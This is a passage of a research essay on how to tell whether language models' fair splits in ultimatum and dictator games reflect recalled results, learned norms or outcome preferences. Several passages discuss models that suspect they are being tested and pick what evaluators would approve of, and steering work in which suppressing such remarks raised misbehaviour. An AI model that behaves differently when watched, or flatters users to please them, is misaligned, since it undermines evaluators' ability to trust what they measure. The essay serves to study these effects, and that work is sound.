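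Another approach, proposed in *The PIMMUR Principles*, is to use models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. That text shouldn't cover experiments devised after about 1950, including the first ultimatum experiment. If such a model still split the money equally, the choice could not come from descriptions of that experiment, although the training text would include a great deal about sharing and haggling.

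### Recognising a game or suspecting a test

A model can recognise which game it is playing without suspecting that it is being tested, and vice versa.

| | No suspicion of a test | Suspicion of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the game | A user asks about a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the model mentions the ultimatum game | The model sees a textbook prompt |
| Does not recognise the game | The model answers an ordinary question about sharing costs | The model finds the kiln story suspiciously neat |

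A model that recognises the ultimatum game may reproduce its published results, while one that suspects it is being tested may choose whatever it expects an evaluator to approve of, probably an equal split in a game about money. A model seeking approval could do this under any story, so the fair choice could remain even if the disguise hid the game perfectly. A researcher might then mistake approval-seeking for a preference or a general rule. The details added to make the kiln story match the textbook version could also make a model more likely to suspect a test.

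Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, studied cooperation in a game with no well-known name. The model has an account on a simulated platform, where it earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits per round for computing. If its balance falls below zero, the platform shuts it down. Each round, it chooses among packages of tasks, which can pay it and another model different amounts. In the ordinary version, GLM 5.3 voiced a suspicion of being tested in 19% of its responses, compared with 4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

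These figures are minimums. Even when Perrault and Wilder told the models outright that they were in an evaluation, the share of responses that mentioned it was far below 100%. The fact that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention an evaluation in the ordinary version is therefore poor evidence that it believed the platform was real.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks. Frontier models wrote that they might be in a test extremely rarely, and the paper treats that rate as a lower bound on how often they were aware of being tested. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress such remarks. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, which suggests that suspicion of being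 tested, or something closely tied to it, had been affecting its choices.

Researchers could use the same technique in fairness games, where Zhang and colleagues have already used it to vary a model's generosity. If a model has a direction that corresponds to "this is the ultimatum game", researchers could use it to reduce recognition without changing the prompt. A second direction for "this is a test" would let them vary the model's suspicion separately.

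## What can persistence or collapse tell us about why a model chose?

If a model still chooses fairly when the game is disguised, that supports one account of its choice only if the fair choice would be less likely under another account. It therefore helps to write down what each account predicts before looking at any results. The table lists these predictions for a model that splits the pie equally in the textbook dictator game and refuses offers below about 30% in the textbook ultimatum game. The last column assumes the model dislikes inequality in what the players end up with.

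| Test | Recall | Learned norm | Outcome preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name removed | Same choice, if the rules still give the game away | Same choice | Same choice |
| New story, same payoffs | Choice may change if the model doesn't recognise the game | Same choice, if the story still looks like sharing | Same choice |
| Unequal endowments | Still gives half the pie | Still gives half the pie | Gives less to a recipient who already has money |
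| Changed payoffs (refusing pays 40) | Threshold stays near 30 | Threshold stays where the norm puts it | Threshold moves |
| Game named on purpose | Choice moves towards the published result, if the model hadn't recognised the game | Same choice | Same choice |

A new story can distinguish recall from a norm or a preference, because only recall requires the model to recognise the game. A norm and a preference predict the same choice in the new story. The endowment and payoff tests can help tell those two apart, because a rule about halving the pie and a wish for equal totals lead to different gifts when the recipient already holds $60.

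Those two tests don't separate recall from a norm, so researchers need to combine them with a new story. A model that gives half under a story it doesn't recognise, and still gives half when the recipient starts with $60, fits the learned-norm account best. But this depends on the norm, because "leave everyone with the same amount" is also a norm and predicts the same gift as a preference for equal totals. So researchers should state the norm before they run the test.

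### How much one fair choice is worth

A model that recalls nothing about a story may still split equally, so we have to compare how likely a fair choice is with and without recall. Bayes' rule uses these likelihoods to calculate how much a fair choice should change our confidence that the model recalled the story. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a model plays a disguised dictator game that it doesn't recognise, and the probability of a fair choice is 0.4 if the recall account is true and 0.85 if either rival is true. One fair choice then favours each rival over recall by 0.85/0.4, or about 2 to 1. A researcher who began with 50% confidence in recall and 25% in each rival should now have 32% confidence in recall and 34% in each rival.

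| Account | Before | After a fair choice | After an unfair choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 32% | 80% |
| Learned norm | 25% | 34% | 10% |
| Outcome preference | 25% | 34% | 10% |

The unfair choice shifts her beliefs more, because it has a probability of 0.6 under recall and 0.15 under the rival explanations, a ratio of 4 to 1. Neither result changes how likely she should think a norm is relative to a preference.

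The example assumes that the disguise works. Suppose that under recall the model splits equally 95% of the time when it recognises the game. If it recognises half of the disguised stories, the probability of a fair choice under recall is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.675, and the ratio drops to about 1.3 to 1. If it recognises 90% of them, the probability is 0.895, slightly higher than under the rivals, and a fair choice provides almost no evidence for or against recall.

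### Why a hundred samples are not a hundred tests

A hundred fair answers to the same story may be no stronger evidence than one, because the 0.4 expresses uncertainty about how the model reacts to that particular story. Suppose that, under recall, four unfamiliar stories in ten happen to lead the model to an equal split, and that it always gives the same answer to the same story. If its first answer is fair, the other 99 will be fair too. A hundred fair answers then have a probability of 0.4, the same as one, and the odds remain about 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds by 0.85/0.4 for each fair answer would wrongly favour the rivals by more than 10³² to 1.

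Real models can come close to this. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in all 100 of Wang and colleagues' dictator games. Araujo and Uhlig cut their repetitions of each prompt from 100 to 50 because the answers and reasons varied so little.

Repeated answers can still show how often a model splits equally under one prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that answers from fresh sessions may be independent draws from a model's own distribution, but are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term "pseudoreplication" for analysing them as if each came from a separate participant. Lin distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing a researcher samples or varies independently. In a study that varies the story,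 the experimental unit is the story.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ, the intra-class correlation, measures how much more alike answers to the same prompt are than answers to different prompts. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With a ρ of 0.171, the design effect was 5.15, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones.

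At the same ρ, a hundred answers to one story count as about 6 independent answers, while ten answers to each of ten stories count as about 39. If a model's answers hardly vary within a story, ρ is close to 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a perfectly correlated group of answers counts as a single observation, so the hundred answers to one story would count as about one answer, and the hundred spread over ten stories as about ten.

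Small rewordings don't solve the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies a different question, groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them. By that rule, five paraphrases of the kiln story count as one story. Fair choices in five separate stories would raise the invented odds to about 43 to 1, but only if nothing else links the results. For example, a model that always picks the middle number would also choose fairly in all five.

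### Other reasons for a fair choice to disappear

A model may keep more money under a new story because it has misunderstood the rules. Researchers can ask it in a separate session what each workshop earns if B refuses the schedule, and exclude any story whose payoffs it gets wrong.

Researchers can also add a related game that has an obvious answer. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used the pie game, in which player A divides a pot between two accounts and player B chooses which account to take. Even a selfish player A should make the accounts equal, because B will take the larger one. All eight models divided the pot almost equally, but Google's Gemma 3 gave nothing in the dictator game. A general inability to follow rules about dividing money is unlikely to explain this, since its answer changed appropriately when the rules did. A disguised version could include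 the same check by letting workshop B choose between two blocks of kiln days.

Misunderstanding can make a model look generous as well as selfish. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, player B can refuse the offer, but player A then keeps the whole pot. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified offering 40% by noting that offers of 40% to 50% are commonly accepted. Gemma 3 justified its tiny offer by predicting that the other player would prefer something to nothing. Both reasons make sense in the ultimatum game, where a refusal costs the proposer money, but not in this dictator game.

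A new story can also bring in a different norm. Cook and colleagues found that models kept more when the prompt presented the decision as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources. They describe this as masking the social context, but currency exchange has its own norms, and few people expect a customer to share her money with the clerk. People also offer less when an experimenter presents a division as a sale.

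Models may infer details that aren't in the story. In Lin's example, a model told that a product is priced at $8 instead of $5 may infer that competitors' prices have risen too. One control is to have people play the same two versions. Another is to ask the model, in a separate session, what split would be appropriate in each story. If its answer is a smaller share for the exchange than for the division, a change of norm is a better explanation than failed recall.

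A change in behavior may also be noise, including sensitivity to details that should not matter. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Researchers should therefore rerun the textbook version with trivial changes of layout and order, and count a story's effect only if it is larger than the effect of those changes.

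Purely random answers also leave a recognisable pattern. A model that used to give exactly 50 and now picks a number from 0 to 100 at random still gives 50 on average, though it rarely splits equally. A drop in the mean to 20 therefore needs another explanation. A responder that answers at random refuses generous offers as often as stingy ones.

Researchers can estimate such errors together with a model's preferences. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) combined a formula for what a player values with measures of short-sighted planning, imprecise choice, a habit of repeating earlier actions and random lapses. The combination predicted new choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning. They warn that without such a correction, a failure to plan ahead may look like selfishness,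 and a wrong idea of what the opponent will do may look like cooperation.

### Other reasons for a fair choice to persist

A model that answers 50 under every story may favour the middle of the scale. The pie game can't test for this because half is the right answer there. Phi 4 chose about half in both of Cook and colleagues' games, as a model with a fixed habit would. Unequal endowments are a good control, but a simpler one is to have the model divide 100 tokens between two accounts of its own, one paying $2 per token and the other $1. Putting all 100 tokens in the $2 account earns the most money, so an answer of 50 suggests a bias toward that number.

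Lin describes a similar case from psychology. LLaMA2-70B passed a test of whether a character in a story had known that a remark would offend someone, but it did so by always answering that the character hadn't known. When researchers varied the stories so that the character sometimes had known, the model still gave the same answer.

Fitting a preference formula to the answers doesn't rule out a habit either, because a model that answered "half" out of habit would also get a high estimate of inequality aversion. Cook and colleagues estimated that most of their models are more averse to inequality than people are. They put Phi 4's dislike of being ahead at about 1.5. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a player with any value above 1 would throw away her own money to reduce her lead, and nobody has shown that Phi 4 does this.

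Another possible explanation is that the model was trained to be agreeable. Developers adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and Cook and colleagues suggest that a model may give up money for a response that users will like. In one of their printed prompts, the user is also the recipient, so a large gift benefits the person asking.

The model's assigned role made a large difference. The study's estimates imply that Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1% when it advised player A, and gave 16% when the prompt addressed it as a player. It gave 44% when the prompt described the game from outside and asked it to take player A's role. Pleasing a recipient who is also the user could explain the rise from 1% to 16%, but not the 44%, because the recipient in that version was player B rather than the user.

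A model may also have acquired a fairness norm by learning to be agreeable, in which case both explanations can be true. They predict different choices when the user doesn't want a fair outcome. If the user openly prefers an unequal split between two other people, a model that seeks approval should switch to it, while one that follows a norm should keep choosing the equal split. Researchers can run this test with users who favour each of the two people in turn.

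Finally, the model may have recognised the game without saying so. Researchers can use a recognition probe to estimate how often this happens, then use that estimate in the Bayesian calculation in place of the invented 50% and 90%.

### Does a model retrieve the selfish answer?

Teo puts his claim that models retrieve the theorists' answer into a formula. He writes a person's choice in a game as

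y(human) = y(strategic) + δ

where y(strategic) is the classical solution and δ is the human correction to it. For a model in a familiar game, δ should be close to zero. For a $100 dictator game, y(strategic) is a gift of 0 and the average person's δ is 28.

GPT-4o's δ in that game is 50, which is nearly twice the human figure and not close to zero. Teo's own table of earlier studies raises the same difficulty, because models in those studies split more equally than people. GPT-3.5 also cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in that table, compared with 37% for people, although the classical solution is to defect. Models do reject fewer unfair offers than people in his summary of the bargaining studies, which fits his claim.

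Some models fit it well. GPT-5 mini made very low offers in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, and one of its explanations was that a rational responder should accept anything above zero. Gemma 3's explanation for giving nothing was "rational self-interest". Teo also cites a study in which ultimatum results moved closer to the theoretical solution as the models' reasoning ability increased. But the other five models that Araujo and Uhlig tested were far more generous, and two of them gave away more than half, which matches neither the theoretical solution nor what people usually offer.

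The claim is compatible with these results if models retrieve what people did in experiments instead of the theoretical solution. Teo already accepts that this can happen when a prompt invites human-like behaviour, because the training text contains examples of it. But most of the dictator prompts don't invite it. The average gift in published dictator games is also 28%, so an equal split would have to come from some other part of the literature, perhaps the ultimatum game, where half is the most common offer.

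Araujo and Uhlig considered whether models copy responses from the experimental literature, which they call "Parrot Mode", and concluded from the models' written reasons that this plays little or no role. This is weak evidence, since they also warn that such reasons don't reliably show how a model reached its offer. Some of the reasons also misuse theory in ways that loose imitation of economics texts could produce, such as calling the ultimatum game zero-sum or applying tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, to a single round.

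Teo proposes four tests of whether a model's δ resembles the human one:

- It should vary with features of the situation, such as the stakes, the wording and how identifiable the opponent is.
- Its distribution should be lopsided in the direction that a psychological theory predicts.
- In repeated games, each choice should depend on the previous one, even after allowing for the state of the game.
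- It should remain stable across five or more paraphrases of the same game.

Araujo and Uhlig found that two features of the situation, the size of the pie and the identity of the players, explained 94% of the variation in offers from DeepSeek's reasoning-trained model. Teo expects any δ in a reasoning model to ignore how the prompt describes the opponent, but DeepSeek's model offered about 27 percentage points more to a person than to another AI. His prediction failed for this model, although he would give up the larger claim only if all four signs appeared.

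The paraphrase test does not reliably distinguish recalling an answer from applying a rule. Teo expects retrieved answers to change with the wording and the human δ to stay steady, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.2. But a model that recognises every paraphrase can retrieve the same answer each time. If that answer is the selfish solution, its δ is always zero and the coefficient is undefined. DeepSeek-V3, which gave about half under Einwiller and colleagues' ten wordings, would probably pass whether it was recalling an answer or applying a rule.

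Teo's better proposal is to use new games. Before testing a model, researchers would search large public datasets to confirm that the game's payoffs and names don't appear there. Nobody could then dismiss an awkward result by claiming afterwards that the model had seen the game. But the search would miss a familiar structure described in unfamiliar words. Even if the kiln story appeared in no dataset, a model could still treat it as an ultimatum game. Bin Tareaf presents his audit as carrying out Teo's design, but he altered well-known games instead of certifying new ones.

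### Can a norm be a model's own value?

Bin Tareaf takes a rejection threshold to indicate a preference over outcomes only if it moves with the incentive. This criterion is sensible because a player who cares about outcomes has to weigh them against each other, so changing what a refusal pays should change when she refuses. But a moving threshold doesn't show a concern for fairness, because a selfish responder's threshold moves too.

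It is harder to interpret a threshold that stays put. Bin Tareaf treats one that sits at the human value, as he thinks Qwen3-32B's does, as memorised. But a player may also hold to a norm because she values it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) treats a departure from the equal-split norm as a psychological cost that makes the outcome worth less to the dictator. A simple formula for this idea, with a pie of $100 and a gift g of up to $50, is

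U = (100 − g) − φ(50 − g)

where φ measures how much she minds each dollar by which her gift falls short of half. If φ is above 1, she gives $50, and if it is below 1, she gives nothing. The recipient's other money doesn't appear in the formula, so she also gives $50 to someone who already has $60. The endowment test would class her with a model reciting an answer, although she gives up money for something she values.

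Changing the price of following the norm could distinguish a model that weighs the norm against money from one that only recites "half". Suppose that every dollar the recipient gets costs the dictator $1.50, and that she still thinks he should get $50. She gives nothing if φ, the weight she puts on the norm, is 1.2, but if φ is 2 she gives him $50 and keeps $25. A model that only recites "half" should give the same answer at any price.

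Even this test has a limit, because a person who never breaks a promise, however much she loses by keeping it, is still acting on a value. When a model keeps to a rule this firmly, researchers can check whether it drops the rule once the reason for it disappears, for instance when the recipient has already agreed to take less. The model's choice should depend on whether the norm applies if it is following one, and on how familiar the wording is if it is reciting an answer.

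A value should also help predict what a model does in other situations. Abels and colleagues tested this with 15 standard measures of preferences and three group dilemmas, such as contributing to a common pool. Preferences estimated from the standard measures did not consistently predict choices in the dilemmas, but statistical models fitted to choices in one dilemma partly predicted choices in the others. Something stable seems to influence choices across the dilemmas, and simple allocation tasks may miss it. However, the language models played characters who were each assigned one of 24 sets of priorities, so the results mainly show how consistently the models act on values that a prompt gives them.

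Zhang and colleagues' steering experiment also suggests a shared disposition, because the direction they found in the dictator game changed the model's choices in three other games. This is easier to explain if the model has one general norm, or one preference over outcomes, than if it stores a separate answer for each game.

Bin Tareaf's criterion therefore tests for preferences over outcomes, but a model that fails it has not necessarily memorised its answer. It also matters little that a model learned its norm in training, since people learn theirs from others. Cook and colleagues write that language models don't want anything, and use "preference" for a structured way of responding to incentives, norms and context. In that sense, if a model follows a norm in stories it doesn't recognise, even though this lowers its own payoff, the norm counts as a value that it acts on. If having a value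 also requires caring about the other player, none of these games can show whether a model has one.
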